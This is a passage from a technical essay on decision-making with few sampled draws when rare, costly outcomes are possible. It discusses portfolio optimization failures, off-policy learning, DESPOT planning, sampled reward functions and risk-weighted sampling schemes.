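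They then suppose that draws take time the agent could spend on further decisions. If a correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, they find that a single draw is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as one draw. Going from one draw to three raises the average payoff per decision from 0.33 to 0.40, a gain of a fifth. But if acting takes as long as nine draws, the two extra draws also lengthen each decision by a fifth, from 10 units of time to 12, so the payoff per unit of time stays the same. Even when acting takes as long as 1,000 draws, the same formula gives an optimum of only 31 draws.

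Vul and colleagues get similar answers for choices among more than two actions. They test up to 32 alternatives, where the optimum reaches about 75 draws when each draw takes the least time in the range they tested. They also consider continuous decisions, such as where to aim at a target, with a payoff that falls to zero far from the correct answer. In data from 25 earlier experiments, they found that people seemed to use more draws when more money was at stake, with a correlation of 0.61 between the logarithm of the stakes and the logarithm of the number of draws.

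Several of Vul and colleagues' assumptions matter for an agent with a computed posterior. They assume that draws are exact and independent, so each draw may correspond to many steps of a Markov chain. They also assume that the agent takes new draws for each decision, and they expect that reusing draws across decisions would make it worthwhile to take more. But it is their assumption that every wrong choice leads to the same loss that fails for rare large losses.

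When all mistakes are equally bad, the best action is the one most likely to be correct, so an unlikely state can never outweigh the others. In the notation of the power plant example, L/c is 2 and the break-even probability is one half. A region with no draws then has to hold about half of the posterior to change the decision, and five independent draws have a 97% chance of hitting a region that large. The two-action model therefore needs only a few draws, while the power plant needs 300,000 because its L/c is 100,000.

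Suppose shutting down the plant brings a loss of c = 10, a meltdown brings a loss of L = 1,000,000, and the probability of a meltdown if the plant runs is 0.001. Running the plant then brings an average loss of 1,000. An operator who decides on one draw runs the plant 99.9% of the time, for an average loss of 999, so the first draw brings almost none of the available improvement. With N draws, for N below 100,000, the average loss is about 10 + 990 × e^(−N/1,000). If each draw added 0.01 to the loss, a thousandth of the loss from a shutdown, the operator would minimize the average total loss by taking about 4,600 draws.

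Vul and colleagues recognize this exception, noting that an agent with few draws may play Russian roulette because none of its draws includes the loaded chamber. In *The high availability of extreme events serves resource-rational decision-making*, Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths (2014) calculate that an agent needs 51 posterior draws to refuse the game 99.99% of the time if surviving has a utility of 1 and dying has a utility of −1 billion. If an equally bad disaster has a probability of one in a million, the agent needs almost 700,000 draws for an even chance of drawing it at least once. That figure comes from Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu's *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, which corrects the 700 million given in the 2014 paper. With fewer draws, the agent will usually accept a gamble with an expected utility of about −1,000.

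### Heavy-tailed losses

A meltdown either happens or does not, but many losses come in all sizes. A common model for large ones is the Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a loss exceeds x is x^(−a), with the smallest possible loss set to 1. The tail index a is lower when very large losses are more common. To find how much of the mean an empty region can hide:

1. For a above 1, the mean loss is a/(a − 1). For a of 1 or less, it is infinite, a case that arose earlier with insurance losses.
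2. The worst fraction p of cases are those with losses above p^(−1/a).
3. Integrating over only those losses gives a/(a − 1) × p^((a − 1)/a). Dividing by the mean leaves a share of p^((a − 1)/a).

| Tail index a | Share of the mean in the worst 0.1% of cases | Share in the worst 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 2% |
| 1.1 | 53% | 35% |

Suppose an insurer uses 1,000 independent draws to estimate the mean of a Pareto loss with minimum 1 and tail index a. It should decline an offer to cover the loss for a premium of 70% of the true mean. In 37% of samples, no draw comes from the worst thousandth of cases. When a = 2, the true mean is 2 and the estimate in these samples averages 1.94, so the insurer still declines a premium of 1.4. When a = 1.1, the true mean is 11 but the estimate averages only 5.1, so the insurer accepts a premium of 7.7 and loses money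 on average.

More draws help very slowly when the tail is this heavy. The missing share of the mean stays within 10% only if the unsampled tail has a probability of at most 0.01 when a = 2, or 0.001 when a = 1.5. When a = 1.1, the limit is 10^−11, and reaching it would take on the order of 100 billion draws. Some models of real losses have even heavier tails. Lieder, Hsu and Griffiths represent insured losses by a Pareto distribution with a = 1, capped at a billion times the smallest loss. The cap keeps the mean finite, but the worst thousandth of cases accounts for two thirds of it.

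### Bounded payoffs

If every payoff lies within a known range, so does the error. Write B for the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. The true expected utility of an action is its average payoff outside the empty region, weighted by 1 − p, plus its average payoff inside, weighted by p. The draws supply only the average outside, so apart from ordinary sampling noise the error is

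p × (average payoff outside − average payoff inside)

which cannot exceed pB in size. The regret has the same limit. The chosen action does at least as well as its rival outside the region, so it can fall behind only inside, by at most B with probability p.

If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and none of 1,000 independent draws lands in a fixed region, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.003 on the region's probability p. Missing the region therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most about 0.003. This is why using few draws does so little harm in the problems Vul and colleagues study, where payoffs never span more than 2. When an agent fits its action to the draws, the selection effect can make p much larger, but once p is known, the loss is still at most pB.

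A bound on payoffs is useful only if the range of payoffs is not too large compared with the differences that matter to the agent. The power plant also has bounded payoffs, with B = 1,000,000. At p = 0.003 the resulting bound is 3,000, which is too large to help the operator decide whether to spend 10 on a shutdown.

### An effective sample size for each action

A single effective sample size (ESS) for the whole sample is the wrong number to check before a decision, because the same draws can be ample for evaluating one action and useless for another. In the power plant, shutting down costs 10 at every draw, so one draw estimates that cost perfectly. The estimate for running depends entirely on how many draws land above the critical temperature. But both actions use the same weights, so an ESS computed from the weights alone is the same for both.

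Elvira and colleagues trace the problem to how statisticians derived that formula. The original definition is N times the variance of an estimate from N posterior draws, divided by the variance of the importance sampling estimate. Both variances depend on the payoff, but the approximations behind the usual formula remove that dependence. The formula always gives a value between 1 and N, so it can't be used to detect an estimate with infinite variance. It also returns to N whenever a particle filter resamples, even if all N particles are now copies of the same particle.

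The effective sample size (ESS) computed from the weights alone can also be too pessimistic. For a standard normal posterior and a normal proposal with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1.5, a large sample of N weighted draws has an ESS of only about 0.83N. But those draws estimate the posterior mean about as precisely as 1.29N independent posterior draws, because the proposal puts more draws far from the mean.

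As an alternative, Elvira and colleagues propose multiplying each weight by the absolute payoff at that draw and applying the same formula to the products:

ESS for an action = (Σ w|U|)² / Σ (w|U|)²

We can consider two actions using the five draws from the earlier example, which have weights 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 and a weights-only ESS of 2.5.

| Draw | Weight | Payoff of action A | Weight × payoff | Payoff of action B | Weight × absolute payoff |
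|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 | −50 | 50 |

For action A the products are equal, so the ESS is 5. For action B they add up to 59 and their squares to 2,539, so the ESS is 59²/2,539, or about 1.4. The new ESS is low for B because the estimate depends almost entirely on the fifth draw, which has only a tenth of the total weight.

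Adding a constant to every payoff U changes this ESS, even though it doesn't change the ranking of the actions. The agent can avoid this problem by replacing U with the difference between two actions' payoffs, since the choice between them depends on that difference.

In the power plant, running is better than shutting down by 10 at a safe temperature and worse by 999,990 in a meltdown. With 1,000 equally weighted draws, the ESS of this difference is 5.02 if five draws land above the critical temperature and 1.02 if only one does. Either way, the operator gets a clear warning that the estimate depends on very few draws. But if none land above it, the difference is 10 at every draw and the ESS is 1,000, the highest possible value.

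No other formula based on the draws can fix this. A second plant could have the same posterior but suffer no damage above the critical temperature. If no draw exceeds that temperature, both plants have the same draws, weights and payoffs at every draw. Any diagnostic calculated from those numbers must give the same result for both, although the operator should shut down the first plant and run the second.

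The operator can use the payoff function to tell the plants apart, because it gives the loss from a meltdown even if no draw contains one. The operator can then calculate the break-even probability, c/L, and compare it with the rule-of-three limit, 3/N. With 1,000 draws, the limit is 300 times the break-even probability for the dangerous plant. This comparison requires knowing in advance which region to worry about, which is easy with one temperature and one critical value but much harder when the loss depends on many parameters.

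## Cases from finance, logged data and learned rewards

One of the most thoroughly studied cases of an optimizer exploiting a small sample comes from finance. An investor has N assets to choose from and a record of their returns over T periods. The investor chooses weights w₁ to w_N, which are the shares of capital held in each asset and add up to 1. A weight can be negative, which means the investor sells the asset short by borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later, and so profits if its price falls.

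If xᵢₜ is the return on asset i in period t, the portfolio's loss in that period is −Σ wᵢxᵢₜ. Expected shortfall at level α is the average loss in the worst 1 − α of cases, so at the 97.5% level it is the average over the worst 2.5%. The investor chooses the weights wᵢ that minimize expected shortfall over the T recorded periods. When α is so close to 1 that only the worst period counts, expected shortfall becomes the maximal loss.

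The draws here are return data rather than posterior samples, but the results below assume that returns are drawn independently from a known distribution, usually a normal one. An agent that draws T sets of returns from its posterior and minimizes expected shortfall over them has the same mathematical problem, so the results also apply to it. The agent can take more draws, though, while the investor has to wait for more history.

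### A profit without risk

Kondor, Pafka and Nagy (2005) found in *Noise sensitivity of portfolio selection under various risk measures* that this minimization sometimes has no solution. An example with two assets and two months is enough to show why.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset A | 2% | −1% |
| Asset B | 1% | −3% |

With a weight of w on A and 1 − w on B, the losses in the two months, in percent, are −1 − w and 3 − 2w. At w = 1 the investor holds only A, and the larger loss is 1%. At w = 4 the investor has sold B short to buy more of A and gains 5% in both months. At w = 100 the gains are 101% and 197%. Both losses fall without limit as w rises, so a larger w always looks better and there is no best portfolio.

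This happens because A did better than B in every sampled month. If B had returned −1% and 0%, each asset would have done better in one month. The losses would be 1 − 3w and w, and the best portfolio would have a quarter of the capital in A, with a largest loss of 0.25%.

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits (2008), in *Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Coherent Risk Measures*, prove that the problem affects every coherent risk measure. A risk measure is coherent if it meets four conditions: a portfolio that never loses has a risk of at most zero, a sure gain lowers the risk by the amount of the gain, doubling a position doubles its risk, and the risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks. Suppose that portfolio u earns more than portfolio v in every sampled period, by a margin of at least m. The proof is then short:

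1. Buy one unit of u and sell one unit of v. This costs nothing and gains at least m in every sampled period, so by the first two conditions its risk is at most −m.
2. Take any portfolio and add k units of this position. The weights still add up to 1.
3. By the other two conditions, the risk falls by at least k × m. Since k can be as large as the investor likes, the risk has no minimum.

The portfolios u and v can be mixtures of many assets, and with more assets it is easier to find a mixture that happened to beat another throughout the sample. Minimizing the maximal loss can fail only if such a pair exists. Minimizing expected shortfall at a lower level can also fail without one, if some portfolio did exceptionally well in the sample.

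### How often the illusion appears

Kondor and colleagues derived the exact probability that a solution exists for the maximal loss. They proved it by induction, but a counting argument gives the same answer. Assume that all assets have the same expected return and that returns are distributed symmetrically around it, as normal returns are.

1. Consider positions that cost nothing, whose weights add up to zero. There are N − 1 free weights. Over T periods, each position has a pattern of gains and losses, such as gain, gain, loss.
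2. There are 2^T conceivable patterns. With N − 1 free weights, the investor can achieve only 2 × [C(T − 1, 0) + C(T − 1, 1) + … + C(T − 1, N − 2)] of them, which is the number of regions that T planes through the origin cut out of a space of N − 1 dimensions.
3. By symmetry, every pattern is equally likely to be among the achievable ones. The chance that "gain in every period" is achievable is therefore the number in step 2 divided by 2^T.

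This equals the probability of getting fewer than N − 1 heads in T − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With two assets and two months, it is one half. For 100 periods, it rises steeply with the number of assets.

| Assets | Chance that some position gains in all 100 periods |
|---|---|
| 30 | 0.001% |
| 40 | 1.3% |
| 45 | 11% |
| 50 | 42% |
| 60 | 97% |

Under these assumptions, any position that costs nothing loses money in half of all possible periods. The region that the sample misses therefore has a probability of one half, which is too large for a tail in the ordinary sense. If the investor had fixed the position in advance, the chance of seeing no loss in 100 periods would be 2^−100, or about 10^−30. An optimizer with 50 assets finds a position with no loss in those periods 42% of the time, which makes this an extreme case of the selection effect. Calafiore and Campi's bound does not apply here,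 because it assumes that the problem has a solution.

### The phase diagram

As N and T grow, the share of heads in the coin tosses approaches one half, so the change from solvable to unsolvable becomes abrupt. With 400 assets and 1,000 periods, the chance of failure is below one in a billion, although N/T is the same as for 40 assets and 100 periods. In the limit, the optimization almost surely succeeds when N/T is below 1/2 and almost surely fails when it is above.

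In *On the Feasibility of Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, Ciliberti, Kondor and Mézard used a technique from the physics of disordered materials to calculate the critical ratio for other values of α. Plotted against α, the ratio forms the boundary of a phase diagram, with solvable problems below it and unsolvable ones above. The ratio stays very close to 0.5 at the levels of α that investors use in practice. It is still 0.4945 at α = 0.8, but it falls to zero as α does.

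A lower α makes matters worse, even though the average then includes more of the data. The added data come from more ordinary periods, in which a portfolio can make a profit, so a negative risk is easier to achieve. At α = 0, expected shortfall is the average return with its sign reversed, and the investor can reduce it without limit by buying an asset with a higher sample average and selling one with a lower average.

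The technique involves a step that nobody has rigorously justified for this problem, so Caccioli, Kondor and Papp (2015), in *Portfolio Optimization under Expected Shortfall*, checked its results against simulations and found complete agreement. They also calculated that as N/T approaches the critical value from the side where a solution still exists, the chosen portfolio's expected shortfall on the sample used to choose it falls to zero, while its true expected shortfall grows without limit.

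### Comparison with variance

Variance, the traditional measure of risk, penalizes gains and losses alike and can't be negative, so it never shows a profit without risk. Minimizing it still goes wrong when the sample is small. Kondor and colleagues measured the damage by dividing the true standard deviation of the chosen portfolio by that of the best one. For large portfolios of independent normal returns this ratio averages

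1/√(1 − N/T)

The ratio is 1.22 with three periods per asset and 1.41 with two, and becomes infinite when N = T. For the maximal loss, the corresponding ratio is larger throughout and becomes infinite at N/T = 1/2.

The difference is large even far from these limits. The table gives the number of periods needed for a portfolio of 100 assets. The variance figures follow from the formula above, and the expected shortfall figures come from Caccioli and colleagues' results at the 97.5% level.

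| Excess risk of the chosen portfolio | Variance | Expected shortfall | Expected shortfall from a fitted normal distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 580 | 3,500 | 680 |
| 5% | 1,080 | 7,200 | 1,270 |

With daily data, 3,500 periods take about 14 years and 7,200 take almost 29. Estimating expected shortfall takes so many periods because it uses only the worst 2.5% of the sample. In the last column, the investor calculates the shortfall from a normal distribution fitted to all the returns. This reduces the requirement by a factor of more than five because the assumed shape supplies the tail that the sample lacks, but it works only because the simulated returns really were normal. Real returns often have heavier tails, and in simulations with such tails, Caccioli and colleagues found larger errors in the estimates that don't use a fitted distribution.

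Kondor and colleagues also tracked the weights in a simulation with 100 identical assets, 500 periods and variance as the risk measure. Each weight should have been 0.01. When they recalculated one weight from a fresh set of 500 periods each time, it jumped wildly. When they moved the window forward one period at a time, the weight changed smoothly but stayed far from 0.01 for most of the simulation. Someone checking it daily would have thought it reliable. A Markov chain can mislead in the same way, because successive estimates share most of their draws.

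Kondor (2014), in *Estimation Error of Expected Shortfall*, took these findings to banking regulators, who were planning to make expected shortfall their standard measure of risk. He warned that the new standard could lead a whole industry to pursue profits that exist only in a recent sample. He called the American housing bubble a large-scale example, but gave no data showing that this mechanism caused it.

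### Banning short sales

Unlimited short selling is unrealistic, and banning it removes the infinite positions. Without negative weights, the investor in the two-asset example puts everything into A, which has a maximal loss of 1%.

Kondor and Varga-Haszonits argue that a ban hides the instability without removing it. The optimizer still moves towards whichever asset did best in the sample, and stops only at the limit. In the next sample, another asset may do best, and the portfolio jumps to a different limit. They consider this worse in one respect, because an infinite position is an obvious error, while a portfolio with several weights at zero looks normal.

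But a ban does limit the harm. If A and B are really independent and equally risky, the best portfolio is half of each, and holding only A raises the standard deviation by 41%. With 100 such assets, the worst mistake is to hold just one, which makes the standard deviation ten times the minimum. An agent with posterior draws gets similar protection from any limit on how far its action can go, but the limit doesn't make its choice within that range more accurate.

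### Policies learned from logs

Websites and hospitals can use records of past decisions to look for better policies. Each record contains a situation, the action taken, the resulting payoff, and the propensity, meaning the probability with which the old policy chose that action. The records contain no payoffs for actions the old policy did not take. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) works around this by weighting each payoff by the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action, divided by the propensity. This is importance sampling with the old policy as the proposal distribution.

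These draws are data too, but they differ from posterior draws because their weights depend on the policy under evaluation. An optimizer can therefore raise its score by changing how much weight the records get.

Suppose a website shows one of ten advertisements to each of 1,000 users, choosing at random, so every propensity is 0.1. For each user, one advertisement is good and nine are bad. The recorded choice is good for 100 users and bad for 900. A new policy can choose separately for each user, and a record has a weight of 10 if the policy repeats the recorded choice and 0 if it does not. The table shows the result when the website estimates each policy's value by dividing the weighted total by 1,000, then chooses the policy with the highest estimate.

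| Payoff of a good / bad advertisement | Policy with the highest estimate | Estimated payoff per user | True payoff per user | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 / −2 | Never repeat a recorded choice | 0 | −1.9 | −1 |
| 2 / 1 | Always repeat the recorded choice | 11 | 1.1 | 2 |

The second row is the same problem with 3 added to every payoff, which should make no difference to the decision. Yet the optimizer goes from avoiding every recorded choice to copying all of them. (The true payoff is for a policy that picks at random among tied unrecorded choices.) Both estimates are better than any policy could achieve. Swaminathan and Joachims called this propensity overfitting in 2015.

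According to *Off-policy Learning for Multiple Loggers* (2019), researchers developed the self-normalized estimator to avoid it. This estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so adding 3 to every payoff adds 3 to every estimate, and no estimate can lie outside the range of the recorded payoffs.

The optimizer can still exploit the self-normalized estimate by repeating the recorded choice for the 100 users who saw a good advertisement and avoiding it for the other 900. Only the good records then have any weight, so the estimate is −1, the best possible value. The true payoff is −1.8, because the policy has learned almost nothing about what to show the 900. In 2022, Liu, Flet-Berliac and Brunskill described a related tendency, in which a policy scores well by departing from the recorded decisions in situations where those decisions turned out badly.

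Sequences of decisions make the problem worse, because the weights multiply at each step. Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 patients, each with ten successive choices between two treatments, and doctors made every choice at random. A new deterministic policy matches all ten choices in a given record with probability 1/1,024. Its estimate therefore depends on only about ten records, each with a weight of 1,024. A search over many policies is likely to find one whose matching patients happened to do well.

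An agent that scores every action on the same posterior draws can't do this, because its weights depend only on the posterior and the proposal. But it becomes possible if the action affects what happens next and the agent saves effort by evaluating one plan with reweighted simulations of another.

### Planning on sampled scenarios

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) studied a case much closer to the original problem. Its agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it maintains a posterior over the state with a particle filter. It plans several steps ahead by sampling from that posterior, so any hypothesis the filter has lost is also missing from the plan.

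DESPOT is their planning algorithm. It works as follows:

1. Draw K scenarios. Each consists of a state from the posterior and a list of random numbers that settles every later chance event. Within a scenario, a given sequence of actions always leads to the same result.
2. Build a tree of possible futures. It branches on every action the agent might take, but only on observations that occur in at least one scenario.
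3. Choose a policy, which specifies an action at each point in the tree that it can reach. Its score is its average payoff over the K scenarios. If the agent later makes an observation that is not in the tree, it falls back on a simple default policy.

The tree is much smaller than a complete one because the number of branches no longer grows with the number of possible observations at each step. But the scenarios divide among the branches, so a policy that responds differently to each observation may base each response on very few scenarios.

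Ye and colleagues designed a small problem to show the effect. An adventurer starts at one end of a row of five cells, with a treasure at the other end. Each move has a 50% chance of wrecking the vehicle, which gives a penalty of 10 and ends the trip. A sensor gives a noisy reading of the treasure's value at every step. Later payoffs are discounted by 5% per step. The best policy is to stay put, because setting out would have an expected payoff of about −1.4 even if the treasure were known to be worth 150, the highest value possible.

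DESPOT without correction chose to stay in all 1,000 trials of 500 scenarios each when there were two possible treasure values, and so two possible readings. With 50 possible values, it chose to set out in about half of the trials.

With two possible readings, there are about 250 scenarios for each reading. With 50, there are about ten scenarios for each, and only about five after a move that wrecks half the vehicles. In a group of five, the chance that no vehicle breaks down on the next move is 1/32, so that move will look safe in one or two of the 50 groups. The optimizer can plan to drive on after the readings where the vehicles happened to survive and to stop after the others. The readings contain no information about breakdowns, but the policy uses them to avoid the breakdowns in its sample.

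The solution that Ye and colleagues adopt is to penalize large policies. The size |π| of a policy π is the number of points in the tree at which it specifies an action, and the agent maximizes

(average payoff over the scenarios) − λ|π|

for some constant λ. They derive this form from a bound that holds for all policies at once. The derivation resembles the earlier one for M possible actions, which added up the chances of failure. If there are A actions, Z observations and at most D steps, each extra decision point multiplies the number of possible policies by up to KDAZ. The allowance for error therefore grows in proportion to

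|π| × ln(KDAZ) / K

The penalty works because five scenarios out of 500 make up only 1% of the average. An apparent gain of 10 in those five raises the score by 0.1, and if λ is 0.1, the penalty for one extra decision point cancels it. In the adventurer problem with 50 readings, the average payoff was −6.06 without the penalty and 0, the best possible, with it. In a version of the video game Pac-Man with 1,024 possible observations, the penalty raised the average score from 270 to 318. It helped little or not at all in problems with few observations.

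The bound justifies the form of the penalty but is too loose to set its size. For the adventurer, it would make λ several hundred, more than any treasure is worth. Ye and colleagues instead chose λ for their main tests by trying values from 0 to 10 on separate training runs.

This experiment is direct evidence that an agent planning on posterior draws can exploit gaps in them, but it does not isolate a missing tail as the cause. A breakdown has a probability of one half, and it is absent from the relevant draws only because the policy divides the sample so finely. A penalty on policy size would not help with a loss that is rare from the start. If a single action has a 0.1% chance of disaster, 500 scenarios will contain no disaster 61% of the time, and a policy consisting of that one action incurs almost no penalty.

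### Sampled reward functions

An agent may also be uncertain about its goal. It then has a posterior over reward functions, which assign values to outcomes, and each draw from it is one possible version of what people want.

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, is an early example. The agent treats the designer's reward function as evidence of what the designer wants, not as the goal itself. If the designer considered only grass and dirt, the reward function gives no information about lava, so the posterior allows lava to be harmless, good or terrible. The agent can sample reward functions from this posterior and choose the plan whose worst payoff across the samples is highest.

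This is the maximal-loss rule from finance, and the same calculation applies. Suppose a plan's payoff is the sum, over features such as lava, of each feature's amount times its unknown weight. The amounts correspond to the investor's portfolio, and each sampled set of weights to one period's returns. If the agent knows nothing about 50 features, so that their weights are as likely to be negative as positive, and it takes 100 independent draws of the weights, there is a 50% chance that some combination of the features is beneficial under every draw. Under the true weights, that combination is as likely to be harmful as beneficial.

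The calculation assumes that the agent can bring about any combination of features, which few real agents can do. More draws also solve this particular problem, since the chance falls below one in a billion with 200 independent draws.

In 2020, Brown and colleagues developed a later method, Bayesian reward extrapolation, which infers a posterior from demonstrations ranked by quality and samples reward functions from it by MCMC. The agent can then calculate a policy's payoff under each sampled reward function. Brown and colleagues used the full distribution of payoffs to flag policies with a high mean and a poor lower tail, whose high mean may come from an error in the learned reward.

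Like any diagnostic calculated from the draws, this check can't reveal dangers missing from them. It also depends on how far into the tail the agent looks. The table uses the 5% quantile for the lower tail, which is the payoff that a policy falls below under at most 5% of reward functions.

| Policy | Payoff under the exact posterior | Mean | 5% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 with probability 0.9, −20 with probability 0.1 | 10.6 | −20 |
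| B | 10 with probability 0.999, −20,000 with probability 0.001 | −10.0 | 10 |
| C | 9 for certain | 9 | 9 |

The check correctly flags A, whose mean is higher than C's but whose lower tail is far worse. It does not flag B, which has the lowest true mean of the three. As with the power plant, 1,000 independent draws miss the bad case 37% of the time, and B then scores higher than C on both measures. More draws would correct the estimate of B's mean, but its 5% quantile is 10 even under the exact posterior.

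## Sampling more heavily where the stakes are

An agent that knows which hypotheses could be disastrous can draw them more often than the posterior would and use importance weights to correct for the oversampling. Policy B from the last table pays 10 with probability 0.999 and −20,000 with probability 0.001. If the agent gives the bad case half of its draws, each bad draw has a weight of 0.002 and counts as −40 in the average, while each good draw has a weight of 1.998 and counts as about 20. The expected average is still the true value, about −10. With 1,000 draws, the standard error is about 1, compared with 20 for draws from the posterior, and there is practically no chance of missing the bad case.

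For a single action, the proposal that estimates expected payoff with the lowest variance is proportional to the posterior times the absolute payoff. But an agent choosing between actions needs precise estimates of the differences between their expected payoffs, which calls for a different proposal.

### From regret to a proposal

Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner (2015), in *Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection*, derive a proposal from a bound on regret. The argument is easiest to follow with two actions, a* and a, where a* is better by δ:

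1. The agent has a regret of δ if it picks a and 0 otherwise. Average regret is therefore δ times the chance of a wrong choice. (With more actions, it lies between that chance times the gap to the second-best action and that chance times the gap to the worst.)
2. Let X be the estimated expected utility of a minus that of a*. The agent picks a only if X is positive. For any t > 0, (tX + 1)² is at least 1 whenever X is positive, so the chance of a wrong choice is at most the average of (tX + 1)².
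3. X has mean −δ. If its variance is V, this average is 1 − 2tδ + t²(δ² + V), and the best choice of t reduces it to V/(V + δ²). Only V depends on the proposal, so the agent should make V small.
4. For N independent draws from a proposal q, V is (1/N) × [∫ p(θ | D)² (U(θ, a) − U(θ, a*))² / q(θ) dθ − δ²]. This is smallest when q is proportional to the posterior times the absolute difference in payoff.

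With more than two actions, nobody knows in advance which comparison will matter, so Abbasnejad and colleagues minimize the sum of the variances over all pairs. The result is

q*(θ) ∝ p(θ | D) × √(Σ (U(θ, a) − U(θ, a′))²)

where the sum runs over all pairs of actions.

The regret bound does little to justify this general formula. Their version of step 2 compares every inferior action with every other action, including the other inferior ones. With three or more actions, those extra terms alone add up to at least 2, which is useless as a bound on a probability because a probability can't exceed 1. They acknowledge that their bounds are not tight for more than two actions. The formula still makes sense as a rule for estimating the differences precisely.

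Suppose the probability of a meltdown is 0.001 in the power plant example, where the loss is 10 for a shutdown and 1,000,000 for a meltdown. The proposal then puts 99% of its draws above the critical temperature. After weighting, each draw counts as one equal vote for running or shutting down. One draw gives the right answer 99% of the time and a majority of three 99.97%, compared with 63% for 1,000 posterior draws. If the meltdown probability is at the break-even point, the votes split evenly, but both choices then have the same expected loss. A single draw from the proposal keeps the average regret below 10 whatever the meltdown probability. Posterior sampling needed about 28,000 draws to do the same.

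The proposal never samples states in which all actions have the same utility, such as the earthquake described earlier. Its samples can therefore be used to rank the actions, but they may give a poor estimate of how well the chosen action will do.

### How well it worked

Abbasnejad and colleagues tested the proposal on three power plants with one temperature each. Over 200 repetitions, they drew from both the posterior and q* by Metropolis sampling and counted how often each set of draws led to the best action. Sampling from q* generally reached the same accuracy with a fraction of the draws.

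They then increased the number of temperatures to 100 and took 200 draws in each of 100 runs. The draws from q* found the best action in some runs, but the posterior draws never did. In this problem, running yields 5,000 if one particular temperature is between 23 and 25. The posterior draws probably missed that range because the chain stayed near the lower of the posterior's two peaks, where temperatures above 23 practically never occur. Rarity does not seem to explain the failure, since the range has a posterior probability of about 6% by direct calculation, and 200 independent draws would include about 11 from it.

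In this problem the decisive outcome is also a large gain rather than a loss, as it is in their other test, where a robot unsure of its position chooses one of four directions. The reward is 400 for reaching a charger, 1 for falling down the stairs and 10 for anything else, so the draws from q* concentrate on positions near the charger. The robot found the best direction after very few draws. These experiments support sampling where rewards differ, but none of them includes a rare catastrophe.

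### A particle filter that keeps risky hypotheses

Thrun and colleagues had applied a similar idea to particle filters in 2001. Their filter uses a risk function r(θ), which is positive and larger for states that would be costly to overlook. It aims to keep the particles distributed in proportion to r(θ) times the posterior. To do this, it changes two steps of the ordinary filter:

1. It draws the initial particles from the prior multiplied by r.
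2. When a particle has moved from θ to θ′, it multiplies the particle's usual weight by r(θ′)/r(θ).

Dividing by r(θ) is necessary because the old particles already reflect the risk of their old states. Without this division, the risk factors would compound every round.

Suppose a fault has posterior probability 0.001 and a risk of 1,000, while normal operation has a risk of 1. About half of the risk-sensitive filter's particles then represent the fault. With 1,000 particles, an ordinary filter has a 37% chance of losing the fault in one round of resampling, while the risk-sensitive filter has almost no chance of losing it.

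Thrun and colleagues calculate the risk function at each state as the difference between the expected future costs in two situations. If the filter is tracking the state well, they assume the robot chooses the action with the lowest long-run cost. If the filter has lost track, they assume a mixture of random and worst-possible actions.

They tested this on Pearl, a robot assistant in a home for elderly people, using sensor data collected at dinner time. The robot had to stay out of parts of a crowded dining room where it might hurt someone. In each test, they gave the filter data from a new location, as if someone had picked the robot up and moved it, and measured how long the filter took to recover.

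| | Ordinary filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor readings to recover, location A | 120 | 89 |
| Location B | 301 | 203 |
| Location C | 63 | 53 |
| Safety violations | 96.1 | 57.4 |

The last row shows how often a simple planner that trusted the most likely position would have crossed a safety boundary. The risk-sensitive filter reduced this by 40%, averaged over 20 repetitions, with almost the same amount of computation. Some of the improvement may come from caution, because the filter places extra particles in dangerous locations. To recover the posterior probabilities, the agent would have to weight each particle by 1/r, which the published algorithm does not do. Without this weighting, the fault in the earlier example would appear to have a probability of one half.

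In a second test, one wheel of a simulated rover jammed against a rock at step 17, and a gear broke on another wheel at step 30. The ordinary filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive filter was nearly exact with 1,000. *Real-time Fault Detection and Situational Awareness for Rovers* (Dearden, Willeke and colleagues, 2004) describes the same test in more detail. With 100,000 particles, the ordinary filter's only error was a slight delay in detecting the faults. With fewer, normal operation remained its most likely state throughout. The risk-sensitive filter identified the true faults with as few as 100 particles.

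But the researchers tuned the rover's losses by hand, so the losses already encoded which faults mattered. The filter also uses the ordinary motion step, so the risk function can preserve and multiply a particle that represents a fault, but it can't create one.

### Extreme events and very few draws

People often overestimate the probability of extreme events. Lieder and colleagues argue that this may result from a sensible way of deciding with few draws. To minimize the variance of an estimated expected utility, a person should imagine each outcome with a frequency proportional to its probability times the distance of its utility from the mean. The mean is what the person is trying to estimate, so they replace it with zero. The proposal becomes

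q(θ) ∝ p(θ) × |U(θ)|

They call this utility-weighted sampling. For a choice between two actions, U is the difference in payoff, and the proposal distribution matches that of Abbasnejad and colleagues. The person imagines a few outcomes, counts how many favour each action and goes with the majority. In the Russian roulette example, one draw leads the person to refuse the game at least 99.99% of the time, while sampling in proportion to probability needs 51 draws to do the same. One draw also leads the person to consider the one-in-a-million disaster at least 99.85% of the time.

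This improves decisions but makes beliefs less accurate, because a person who also judges probabilities from the few imagined outcomes will overestimate how likely the extreme ones are. In their model of insured losses, Lieder and colleagues calculate that such a person would overvalue insurance by about 244% divided by the number of draws.

To test the prediction about beliefs, Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people to estimate how many of 1,000 Americans had experienced each of various events in 2013, and excluded 17 who failed attention checks. The more extreme people considered an event, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.53 across 37 events. Participants overestimated the frequency of murder by a factor of 972 on average, and that of headaches by only 6%. This is consistent with utility-weighted sampling, but the extreme events were also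 rarer, and the researchers note that the experiment can't separate the effect of extremity from that of rarity.

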